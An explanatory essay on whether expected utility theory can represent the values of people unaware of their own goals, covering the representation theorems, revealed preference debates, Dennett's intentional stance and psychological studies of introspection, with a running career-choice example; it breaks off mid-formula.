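# Can a decision theory represent the values of people who are unaware of many of their own goals?

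## What does it mean for a decision theory to represent someone's values?

Decision theory studies how the choices of an agent, usually a person, fit with its beliefs and desires. In the standard version, expected utility theory, probabilities measure how likely the agent thinks various states of affairs are, and utilities measure how strongly it favours them. The agent chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities. In *Decision Theory*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Probability and Philosophy*, Buchak distinguishes three uses of the theory: prescribing how people ought to choose, describing how they do choose, and inferring what someone believes and wants from what she does.

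Each of these uses puts an agent's desires into a single utility function. But people are often unaware of what motivates them. If someone turns down a well-paid job for reasons she would sincerely deny, it is unclear what the numbers in her utility function represent.

A preference is a ranking of one option above, below or level with another. Decision theorists write A ≻ B when an agent prefers A to B, A ~ B when the agent is indifferent between them, and A ≽ B when the agent ranks A at least as high as B. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

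Ana is choosing a career, and she ranks research above teaching and teaching above office work. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, but so do 100, 2 and 1. The choice between them matters when outcomes are uncertain. If a job offers even odds of ending up in research or office work, its average value is 2 with the first set of numbers, the same as teaching, but 50.5 with the second, far above teaching. Ana's ranking cannot determine which set is right because it does not show how much more she values one career than another.

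Gambles supply the missing information. Ana, it turns out, is indifferent between teaching for certain and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of research and a 0.3 chance of office work. Set research at 1 and office work at 0. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so the lottery has an expected utility of

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

and teaching, which Ana ranks level with it, must have a utility of 0.7 as well. These numbers have consequences for choices that nobody has yet offered her. The post with even odds of research or office work has an expected utility of 0.5, so she should turn it down for a certain job in teaching. A post with a 0.4 chance of research, a 0.5 chance of teaching and a 0.1 chance of office work comes to 0.4 + 0.35 + 0 = 0.75, and she should take it.

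### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Early versions of decision theory used money where later ones use utility. In a 1654 letter to Pierre Fermat, Blaise Pascal valued a gamble at its average payout, so a sure $100 was worth the same as an even chance of $50 or $150. Most people would rather have the sure $100. Daniel Bernoulli accounted for this in 1738 by letting each further dollar count for less than the one before, but he used the same formula for everybody. The natural solution is to give each person their own utility function, but as Buchak points out, it is doubtful that people can find their precise utilities by introspection.

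In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a person's whole utility function from her preferences between pairs of options. This works, in Buchak's words, "even if an agent's utility function is opaque to her". They assumed that her preferences meet four conditions, called axioms. The expression pA + (1 − p)B stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may themselves be lotteries.

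1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can rank any two options, if only as level.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The ranking does not run in a circle.
3. Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, there is a probability p such that pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. For Ana's three careers, p is 0.7.
4. Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing the same third prospect into both options leaves their order as it was.

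All four are disputed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson doubt that a rational person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, as completeness would require. Transitivity has a stronger defence. If Ana preferred research to teaching, teaching to office work and office work to research, she would pay a little to swap research for office work, a little more to swap that for teaching, and more again to get back to research, leaving her where she began but with less money. Continuity looks wrong to people who say they would accept no risk of death for $10, although they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Many people violate independence in well-known experiments.

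Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any two lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where EU(L) = Σ pᵢ · u(oᵢ)

and pᵢ is the probability that lottery L gives to outcome oᵢ. A result of this kind is a representation theorem: a proof that, if preferences meet stated conditions, one can describe them as maximising some utility function.

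The proof constructs u in much the same way as Ana's numbers were found. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Continuity guarantees that for every other outcome there is a gamble between the best and the worst that the agent likes exactly as much, and the outcome's utility is the probability of the best in that gamble. By independence, the agent is indifferent when each outcome in a lottery is replaced by its matching gamble. If she also treats a lottery over lotteries as the single lottery it amounts to, the result is a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes. In the last of Ana's posts, replacing the 0.5 chance of teaching with its 0.7 gamble leaves her with a 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75 chance of research and otherwise office work, and 0.75 is the expected utility calculated earlier. Of two lotteries, the agent prefers the one that gives the larger chance of the best outcome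 after these replacements.

Setting the endpoints at 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If u represents Ana's preferences, so does any u′ = a · u + b where a is positive, and no other function does. With a = 10 and b = 20, her utilities become 30 for research, 27 for teaching and 20 for office work. Teaching is still seven tenths of the way from office work to research, and the ranking of lotteries doesn't change. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes, but the larger of two temperature gaps is the same on both scales. The numbers therefore don't measure how much Ana cares about her career in absolute terms. Steele and Stefánsson describe two people who give identical answers about every lottery, though the top option may be everything one of them hoped for and only the least bad option for the other.

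The probabilities in Ana's lotteries were given, but those in career choices seldom are. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to do without given probabilities. He treated an act as a function from states of the world, which the agent can't control, to outcomes. Accepting a short research contract leads to research if the funding council renews the grant and to office work if it does not. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences between acts satisfy six axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, with exactly one probability function over states and a utility function that is again unique up to scale and zero point. The probabilities are inferred from preferences between bets. If Ana would rather stake a prize on the grant's renewal than on its refusal, she must think renewal more likely. This inference requires that the prize be worth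 as much to her in either event, and that changing the prize not change which event she bets on. Two of the axioms ensure this. Another allows events to be divided as finely as one likes, as with repeated coin tosses, so that her judgements of which events are more likely determine numerical probabilities.

### Choices, mental states and endorsed values

Neither theorem refers to goals or values. A goal is something that an agent's behaviour tends to bring about because the agent's internal organisation works towards it. A value is what matters to a person for its own sake, whether or not she can say so. A person's goals can differ from her values. For example, a smoker who longs to give up has the next cigarette as a goal but may place no value on it. An unaware goal is one that influences a person's choices although she cannot sincerely report it or use it in deliberation.

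Suppose Ana has a goal she is unaware of. She sincerely says that she wants to do research because she enjoys the problems, but she is also drawn to whatever her father will admire. He admires research and doesn't care about the other two careers. How this goal affects her utility function depends on what the function is meant to represent.

One answer is that it represents only her choices. A utility function of this sort is an as-if representation, which fits an agent's choices but need not describe what happens in the agent's mind. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory* says that rational decision makers "merely act as if they maximize subjective expected utility". Goals Ana is unaware of still affect her choices, but a utility function can fail to fit those choices if its list of outcomes leaves out something that matters to her. Suppose she can have either certain teaching or an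 even chance of research or office work. She takes teaching when her father will never hear how it went, as her utilities predict, but takes the gamble when he will hear. No assignment of numbers to research, teaching and office work fits both choices, because with research at 1 and office work at 0, the first choice puts teaching above 0.5 and the second puts it below.

A modeller can restore the fit by splitting the research outcome according to whether Ana's father hears about it. If research that he hears about has a utility of 1.6 on the old scale, the gamble is worth 0.8 when he will hear and 0.5 when he will not. Teaching is worth 0.7, so both choices maximise expected utility. Splitting outcomes this way is respectable practice because, as Steele and Stefánsson explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, outcomes have to be specific in every way that matters to the agent's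 evaluation. A modeller would normally find out what matters by asking, but Ana cannot name her father's admiration, so somebody has to detect it in her behaviour. And a modeller who may split outcomes at will can make any pattern of choice look consistent, which makes it uninformative to say that a utility function fits her. Modellers usually limit the splitting, either by trading fit against simplicity or by refusing distinctions that no one could reasonably care about. The second limit can rule out a goal that someone is unaware of, since people may be moved by things that they would think it unreasonable to care about.

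Utilities may instead represent the mental states that cause a person's choices. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) gives the example of Franz, who wants coffee, believes that Starbucks has it, and buys a cappuccino there. A behaviourist treats his desire and belief as ways of re-describing a pattern in his behaviour, while a mentalist thinks they are as real as electrons, which also can't be observed directly. Economists mostly favour the behaviourist interpretation and philosophers the mentalist one. *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha, 2016) argues that the choice between them should depend on whether the aim is to describe people or to advise them.

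On the mentalist interpretation, the figure of 1.6 must describe Ana's actual desires as well as fit her choices. She might have a single strong desire for research that her father knows about. She might instead have a desire for research worth 1 and a separate, unnoticed desire for his admiration worth 0.6. Or she might have no desire for his admiration, and a phone call from him might simply set off a habit of saying yes to research. The same function fits all three cases on the occasions described, and Savage's theorem does not settle which one is true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Steele and Stefánsson grant that the probabilities and utilities the theorem yields need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, though they think the best explanation of her preferences will usually be that they are. That inference is weakest when the person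 herself reports different beliefs or desires.

According to Steele and Stefánsson, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one option is more desirable than another, and they think this judgement explains the choice and is distinct from it. If her father's admiration influences Ana's choices without being part of any judgement she makes, then her choices do not reveal her preferences in this sense, and utilities computed from those choices will misrepresent them.

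The most ambitious answer is that a utility function represents the values a person would endorse on reflection. The philosopher David Lewis (2009) defines values in this way in *Dispositional theories of value*, where something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. This definition raises the questions of which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. The economist John Harsanyi similarly distinguished a person's actual preferences from her informed preferences, which are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts. He considered informed preferences about drug addiction in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* reports that by 1997 he was arguing that normative questions call for informed preferences.

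One of the relevant facts for Ana is that she has been choosing partly to make her father proud. If she were told this, she might be embarrassed and resolve to ignore him, in which case research should count for 1 whether or not he hears of it. Or she might decide that making him proud is one of the things she lives for, in which case 1.6 is right. Her past choices are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which number belongs in the function. Asking her does not settle it either while she is unaware of this motive.

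Whether decision theory can represent the values of people who are unaware of many of their goals is therefore a question with three versions:

- Is there one utility function that fits what such people choose, over outcomes that the modeller has not tailored to each choice after the event?
- Do the numbers in that function correspond to the desires that produce the choices, including desires that the person cannot report?
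- Do they match what the person would stand by if she came to know her own goals, and can anyone find that out before she does?

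## Does the theory require people to know their own values?

The axioms of expected utility theory do not require people to be aware of their own values. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms constrain how Ana ranks careers and lotteries, and she can satisfy all of them even if she gives false reasons for her rankings or no reasons at all. The same is true of Savage's axioms. If her preferences meet the axioms once a modeller treats research her father hears about and research he does not hear about as different outcomes, the same utility function represents them whether or not she knows why she cares if he hears.

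She does not need to calculate expected utilities either. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* stresses that the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which acts a rational agent chooses, but not how the agent arrives at them. Most people, for example, brush their teeth out of habit, and that habit may reliably lead them to the act with the highest expected utility.

Being unaware of a goal therefore doesn't prevent a person's choices from being represented as if the person were maximizing a utility function. This result is weaker than it sounds, because any choices can be represented this way if there are no limits on what the utility function may range over.

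### A utility function for any behaviour

Let h* be everything that an agent actually does, in order, and let h be any course of action open to her. Define

u(h) = 1 if h = h*, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

The function u assigns utility 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything she might have done instead, so she has maximised utility. Its ranking is complete and transitive, with the course of action she took, h*, at the top and all the alternatives tied below it. Ana would maximise such a function even if she paid to swap research for office work, office work for teaching, and teaching for research again. Her preferences between careers would be circular, but u ranks whole courses of action, and she took only one of those. A man with hiccups and a stone rolling downhill also maximise functions of this kind.

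Nobody could have used this function to predict Ana's swaps, because writing it down requires already knowing h*. It doesn't summarise them either, since it is as long as the record of what she did. If she had kept her research post, another such function would have fitted her just as well. So the fact that some function fits is no evidence about what she wants, including whether she craves her father's admiration or is indifferent to it.

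### What makes a fit informative

The usual remedy is to attach utilities to outcomes instead of acts. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) illustrates the difference with a man who joins a riot against the government. His action reveals only that he preferred to riot, which is true of anyone who riots, and a utility function over acts records no more than this. He may want a change of government, or he may only think it dangerous to stay on the sidelines. A utility function over outcomes, such as a new government and his own safety, can predict what he does next. If he cares only about safety, he will stay at home once bystanders are no longer at risk.

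A modeller also has to assume that utilities stay the same from one situation to another, at least for a while. If research could be worth 1 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday, almost any sequence of choices would fit the theory, even with the outcomes specified. The axioms do not rule out such changes, because they concern an agent's preferences at one time.

Simplicity matters too. Suppose Ana makes a hundred choices among jobs and lotteries. The trivial function needs a hundred entries, one for each choice. A function over four outcomes needs four numbers: 1.6 for research that her father hears about, 1 for research that he doesn't, 0.7 for teaching and 0 for office work. The 1 and the 0 fix the scale, so the modeller can adjust only the other two. If two numbers account for a hundred choices, that is good evidence that they capture something about her.

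They also yield predictions. Ana might be offered a choice between certain teaching and a lottery that gives her research with probability p and office work otherwise. When her father will not hear the result, she should take the lottery only if p is above 0.7. When he will hear, she should take it if p × 1.6 > 0.7, so whenever p is above about 0.44. At p = 0.6, she should refuse the lottery in the first case and accept it in the second. If she refuses both, the function is wrong. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes economists as working in much the same way. They estimate a utility function from observed choices and use it to infer what people will choose from new sets of options.

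Under these restrictions, a utility function can be wrong about Ana, for example because it leaves out a goal that nobody has noticed. An economist who lists only the three careers will wrongly predict that she refuses the 0.6 lottery both times. If the economist has found the goal, Ana's own ignorance of it doesn't make the utility function wrong.

### Summaries of choice or states of mind

A utility function that predicts choices well may still only summarize them. The view that utility functions are just summaries of choices, known as revealed preference theory, grew out of an attempt to get rid of utility. Economists had come to think that nobody could measure it, and a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson aimed at "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis" by deriving the laws of consumer demand from observable choices alone. As Beck recounts, the programme ended up bringing utility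 back. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker found conditions on choice strong enough to yield all the same laws, and anyone whose choices meet those conditions has a utility function that yields the same kind of demand.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defend a radical version of the summary view. As Dietrich and List describe it, only choices count as evidence for or against an economic theory, and two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. One theory might attribute Ana's choices to an unnoticed desire for her father's admiration, and another to a habit of saying yes to research. If both imply the same choices, an economist has nothing to decide between them. A psychologist also couldn't refute a model of Ana by discovering what motivates her. Econlib (2006), in a review of the paper, calls the underlying principle sensible, since a study of cats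 cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but objects that Gul and Pesendorfer separate economics from psychology too sharply.

Dietrich and List object that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Better instruments and experiments also provide new evidence, and Dietrich and List see no reason why economists should refuse to consider what people say about themselves or what psychologists measure. *How mindless is standard economics really?* adds that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices.

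Beck raises two further objections to identifying preferences with choices. The first is that inferring preferences from choices requires knowing what the agent believes. Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who identifies her preference with her choice will conclude that she likes wasabi by the spoonful and will mispredict her next meal. The second is that economists cite preferences as causes of choices, but if Ana's preference for research simply is her choosing research, it cannot have caused that choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that explanations need not cite causes, because fitting one choice into a wider pattern also explains it.

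Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, answers the objection about belief by accepting a limited role for mental states. The modeller describes the options as the agent believes them to be, and includes any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change her choice. Preferences are still patterns in her choices among the options described this way. Ana knows whether her father will hear about her job, and her choice depends on it, so the rule includes his hearing in the description even though she doesn't know that it influences her. Beck replies that the rule relies on motives without calling them motives. A feature affects someone's choice because something in her motivation responds to it, so a modeller who finds out which features matter has found out what moves her. To apply Thoma's rule to Ana, the modeller has to discover at least that something in her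 responds to whether her father will hear.

Opponents of the summary view disagree about how aware people must be of their preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that a preference is a total comparative evaluation, a judgement that one option is better than another, taking everything relevant into account. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, groups this with views that require people to have conscious access to their preferences. Dietrich and List are functionalists, who identify a mental state by how it responds to circumstances and combines with other states to produce behaviour, which it can do without the person noticing it.

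Thoma doubts that people have the attitudes that either view needs. She imagines a woman making coffee while half asleep, on a morning when she isn't running late and has no important meeting. The woman knows she likes the taste of coffee more than tea. But she would have made tea to stay calm before a meeting, so a model that fits her choices must rank options as specific as coffee on a morning when she has no meeting and isn't late, with everything else that could change her mind also specified. She has never formed an attitude to anything so detailed. Her choices can still be consistent at that level of detail, and on the summary view that is enough for the model to apply. By this argument, someone who knows all her own motives may still have no conscious preferences of the kind the theory uses.

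According to Beck, a functionalist can answer that the woman's preference is the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on one morning and tea on another. Only parts of it need to be conscious, and only parts need to be active on a given day. An observer who sees her only on mornings without meetings might conclude that she always prefers coffee to tea. This ranking adequately summarizes the observed choices, but it is false as a description of the mechanism, which also responds to meetings. An observer who has seen Ana choose only when her father would not hear about it is in the same position.

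On the summary view, Ana's unaware goal helps determine which outcomes the modeller should list, but the finished function does not imply that she has it. For a functionalist, the goal can be part of her preferences, and psychological evidence can show that a function omitting it is wrong. The goal creates the most difficulty for the view that preferences are conscious evaluations. If her father's admiration affects her evaluation of research without her knowledge, she lacks access to part of the basis for that evaluation. If it influences her choice without affecting her evaluation, her preferences do not determine what she chooses, but Hausman's account requires them to.

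### Dennett and the thermostat

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour others can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent. Someone who takes this intentional stance works out what the system ought to believe in its circumstances, what it ought to want, and what it would rationally do as a result. One can also predict a system from its physics, or from what its maker designed it to do.

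This test excludes the trivial utility function. Someone might claim that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes it can do so by standing still. The claim fits everything the lectern does, but as Dennett pointed out, it doesn't help people predict anything they couldn't have predicted without it.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees is a harder case. If we describe it as wanting the room at 20 degrees and believing that the room is at 18, we correctly predict that it will turn on the heating. The description also covers its mistakes, such as turning the heating off in a cold room when someone holds a candle near the sensor. But someone who knows only that a switch closes when the sensor is below 20 degrees can make the same predictions. And if an electrician mistakenly connects the switch to an air conditioner, the thermostat will keep cooling a cold room, whereas a person who wanted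 warmth would soon stop.

Dennett included thermostats at the bottom of his scale of believers, and he denied that real beliefs begin at a precise point. If engineers give a thermostat several ways of detecting cold and several ways of warming the house, its behavior becomes easier to predict from its goal than from its wiring. On his view, Ana has the goal of winning her father's admiration, whether or not she is aware of it, if ascribing it to her predicts what she does better than the alternatives do. Suppose she still takes the gamble when her father will learn the result from a cousin instead of by phone. We could predict that choice from the goal, but not from a habit triggered only by his phone calls.

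### Using the theory to decide

An economist who describes Ana can assign a number to her father's admiration without her help. When Ana uses the theory as a guide, she can calculate only with the outcomes and utilities that she has thought of. If she is offered either a certain teaching job or a gamble with even chances of research and office work, her utilities for the three careers give 0.7 for teaching and 0.5 for the gamble, so she takes the teaching job. But her father will hear the result, and the function that fits the choices she makes without calculating gives the gamble a value of 0.8. Expected utility theory therefore advises her against the gamble when it is applied to the goals she can name, even though it predicts that she will gamble when it is fitted to her behaviour.

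She cannot find the missing goal by checking her preferences for consistency, because it is absent from all of them. Her utilities for the three careers satisfy every axiom, and nobody could take her money through a cycle of trades. Whether she has made a mistake depends on whether she would endorse the goal. If she would, her choice leaves her 0.1 worse off on this scale, but if she would reject it, leaving it out of the calculation has kept it from deciding her career.

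How she arrives at her numbers also matters. If she lists what she wants from a job, such as interesting problems, good pay and long holidays, and weights each item, her father's admiration gets no weight. If she instead answers questions about gambles, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, that goal can affect her answers, because she may picture telling him the news each time she imagines getting a research post. She will then be indifferent between teaching and a lottery with only about a 0.44 chance of research (0.7 ÷ 1.6). Her utilities now reflect a goal she still cannot name, but they mislead her when he will never hear the result. If she follows them then, she will choose an even chance of research over certain teaching, although without his admiration at stake she would want a chance of at least 0.7.

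Dietrich and List report that Okasha thinks the summary view suits the theory best when people use it for advice. The only advice for Ana is then to keep her choices consistent with one another. She can follow it without understanding her motives, because she can notice that her preferences are circular without knowing why. But if she has no preference yet between research and teaching, consistency alone may not determine which she should choose.

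Expected utility theory does not recommend calculating before every choice. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares turning left or right with stopping to work out the expected utility of each. If working it out takes effort, one of the two turns will generally have a higher expected utility than stopping, because the calculation can only lead to one of the same turns, later and after more effort. A musician who tried to calculate which note to play next would probably ruin the performance. When people choose by habit or feeling, goals they are unaware of can still influence what they do. Those goals are most likely to be left out of slow, high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a career, where people have the time and the reason to list what they want.

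## How much of what people want are they unaware of?

Psychologists have long asked people to explain their own choices and checked the answers by experiment. The results seem to conflict. In some studies people are wrong about almost everything that influenced them, and in others they describe their own decisions very accurately. Much of the conflict disappears once it is clear what the people in each study did not know. Ana, for example, could be ignorant about her desire for her father's admiration in four ways:

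- She may not know that she has this goal.
- She may know that she has it but misjudge its weight, perhaps thinking that his opinion could only settle a tie.
- She may know the goal and its usual weight but not notice that it influenced a particular choice, such as turning down a teaching post last spring.
- She may not know where the goal came from.

These affect her utility function differently. If Ana doesn't know she has the goal, she will leave her father out when she lists outcomes. If she misjudges its weight, her list will be right but her numbers will be wrong. She might assign a utility of 1.1 to research that he hears about, when her choices imply 1.6. She would then expect to choose teaching for certain (0.7) over an even chance of that research (0.55), though she would actually take the chance. If she overlooks the goal's influence on one past choice, she will explain that choice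 wrongly but may still know what she wants. If she doesn't know where the goal came from, her numbers stay the same, although learning its origin might change whether she endorses it. A goal whose weight or origin she gets wrong is not an unaware goal, since she can still report it and deliberate about it.

### Influences that people miss

The best-known experiments test whether people notice what influenced a particular choice. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports two studies in which interviewers asked passers-by in shops which of four garments was of the best quality. In one, 378 people compared different nightgowns, and in the other, 52 people compared pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. People in both studies favoured garments on the right, and they chose the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned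 position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

People also reported being influenced by things that had no apparent effect on them. In another of the studies, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene. Yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it made the scene more moving.

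Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs. For example, a stocking's knit seems a more plausible reason to prefer it than its place on a table. If so, people will often be right, because the plausible cause is often the real one, but an outsider could be right in the same way. Nisbett and Wilson therefore count a person as aware of an influence only if she reports it more accurately than an observer who has a general description of the situation.

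Nisbett applied this standard in an experiment with Nancy Bellows. Women read the file of someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors: whether the file said that the applicant was attractive, that she had superb academic credentials, that she had spilled coffee at her interview and that she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how each factor had affected each rating. Because readers saw different versions, the researchers could calculate each factor's actual average effect. Observers who had not read the file guessed the effects.

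A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they show no such pattern. For ratings of intelligence, readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, and observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and observers did about as badly. The two groups agreed closely on all four ratings, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99, which suggests that both relied on the same common-sense theories. But each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one for each factor, so badly misjudging one or two factors could reduce a high correlation to zero.

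Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other weaknesses. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In several studies the hidden influence may have been only one of many causes, and people who named a different cause may have named a more important one. The researchers had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the stocking study asked people what caused their decision. Someone can be aware of deciding, and of how she decides, without knowing everything that caused her to decide that way.

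The main difficulty for decision theory is that the stockings' position affects shoppers' choices but isn't one of their goals. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers habitually look along the row before choosing, which favours whatever they see last. An as-if utility function fitted to these choices would have to give extra utility to the right-hand end of the table, but it would describe a habit rather than something the shoppers value.

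A second group of experiments, on choice blindness, tests the reasons people give for their choices. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues published the first in 2005. As *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes it, participants saw 15 pairs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain the choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. Participants missed 87 percent of the swaps at the time, and 70 percent were still undetected after the experiment.

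Many participants then explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Some praised features that only the rejected face had, which cannot have been their reasons for choosing the other one. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, these explanations did not differ significantly from explanations of real choices in how certain, specific or emotional they were. A fluent and confident explanation is therefore poor evidence that someone knows why she made a choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented this method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many people had cited but no research programme had carried on.

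Choice blindness doesn't show that people's explanations of their real choices are false, however, and it doesn't reveal any hidden goal. It may be most likely when people hardly care which option they get. If someone's utilities for two photographs are 0.50 and 0.52, a swap makes almost no difference to her. *People confabulate with high confidence* similarly proposes that people invent reasons when their original decision rested on weak internal evidence. If so, they could still have good access to their stronger preferences. But researchers have also found choice blindness in moral judgements and in reports of symptoms, and *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues that forgetting alone does not explain it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that they can detect a swap without reporting it.

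The clearest demonstration that something outside awareness can affect motivation comes from *How the Brain Translates Money into Force* (Pessiglione et al., 2007), in which 18 people squeezed a handgrip for money. Each trial began with a picture of a £1 or 1p coin, flashed between two patterns that made it hard to see. The harder people squeezed, the more of the coin's value they kept. They could see coins shown for 100 milliseconds, but they reported seeing almost none of those shown for 17 or 50 milliseconds. They squeezed harder for pounds than for pennies at all three durations.

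To check that people had not seen the briefest coins, the researchers showed them the same displays again and made them guess which coin had appeared. People squeezed harder for pounds even when the analysis included only displays for which their guesses were no better than chance. *Splitting Motivation* describes another version of the task, in which each coin flashed on one side of the visual field so that it reached only one half of the brain. People then squeezed harder for more valuable coins only with the hand that half controls.

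The participants in the 2007 experiment knew that they wanted money and were squeezing to get it, but they didn't know how much was at stake on a given trial. Decision theorists would usually treat this as missing information about the world, which belongs with the agent's beliefs, not her utility function. The experiment shows that a reward can influence effort without the person knowing its size, but not that someone can be unaware of wanting the reward.

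### Where preferences come from

People can also know that they have a preference but be wrong about how they acquired it. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own views. People who feel that they chose freely to write such an essay tend to shift their opinions towards what they wrote. Bem and McConnell then asked the participants what they had thought a week earlier, before writing. Their opinions had changed substantially, but they said that they had held the new opinions all along. A control group had no trouble remembering their earlier views.

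Monetary rewards can also create preferences whose origins people don't know. In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) showed people cues that they did not consciously see, and followed some cues with monetary rewards and others with losses. People came to choose the rewarded cues more often. Someone in this position could know that she tends to pick one option, but she could not attribute the tendency to the rewards that produced it.

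Psychologists once hoped to show that whole goals could start in this way. In 2001 John Bargh and colleagues used a technique known as goal priming, and reported that people who had come across words such as "succeed" and "achieve" in a word puzzle did better at later puzzles. They argued that the words had set off a goal of performing well without people realising it. In 2013 Christine Harris and colleagues tried twice to replicate the result and found no effect. But a 2016 meta-analysis of many experiments with priming words, by Evan Weingarten and colleagues, found a small average effect on behaviour, and a larger one when the words concerned things people already valued. In *Motivational goal-priming with or without awareness produces faster and stronger force exertion* (2018), Takarada and Nozaki paired words about effort with pleasant words and reported stronger handgrips whether people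 could read the effort words clearly or barely see them.

These findings are shaky evidence that stray words can set off a goal. Even if the effect is real, we learn little from it about goals people are unaware of, because a student who works harder after reading "succeed" presumably knows that she wants to do well. She is unaware only of what prompted her to pursue that goal just then. The effect is also larger for things people already value, which suggests that the words strengthen existing goals rather than create new ones.

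This kind of ignorance matters most if a utility function is meant to represent the values people would endorse on reflection. A person who discovers that she likes a symbol only because it once came with money might decide to ignore that preference.

### How well people know the weight of their reasons

The strongest evidence that people know themselves comes from studies of how much weight they give different considerations. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make many choices, inferred from those choices how people had decided, and compared this with how people said they had decided.

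In the main task, participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the amount of traffic nearby. Participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing, so that they would read the table. They were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would be asked about it later. Another group chose between real films, described by features such as plot and dialogue, and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

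The researchers then fitted mathematical models to each person's choices. The standard model assigns each option a value

V = Σ wᵢ · xᵢ

where xᵢ is the option's score on attribute i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the weight the person gives that attribute. Weights run from −1 to 1, with negative weights for things the person dislikes. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20 and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.4 and 1.0. Home A is then worth 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.695, and home B is worth 0.50.

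People do not always weigh things so carefully, and the researchers also allowed for three shortcuts. A person may look at only one attribute, may give equal weight to every attribute she considers, or may ask only which home is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. Applied to the two homes, these methods give different values:

| Method | Home A | Home B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighing | 0.695 | 0.50 | A |
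| Size only | 0.9 | 0.4 | A |
| Equal weights | 1.0 | 1.4 | B |
| Better or worse, with weights of 0.75 and 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 | A |

Three of the four methods lead to home A, so one choice reveals little about how a person decides. A hundred choices with different scores reveal much more. The shortcuts can combine, which gives six possible methods in all, counting full weighing. The researchers calculated how well each method explained a participant's choices, penalising the more flexible methods because they can fit almost anything. They also let people make occasional slips by treating choice as a matter of probability. With two options, the chance of choosing A is

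P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B))))

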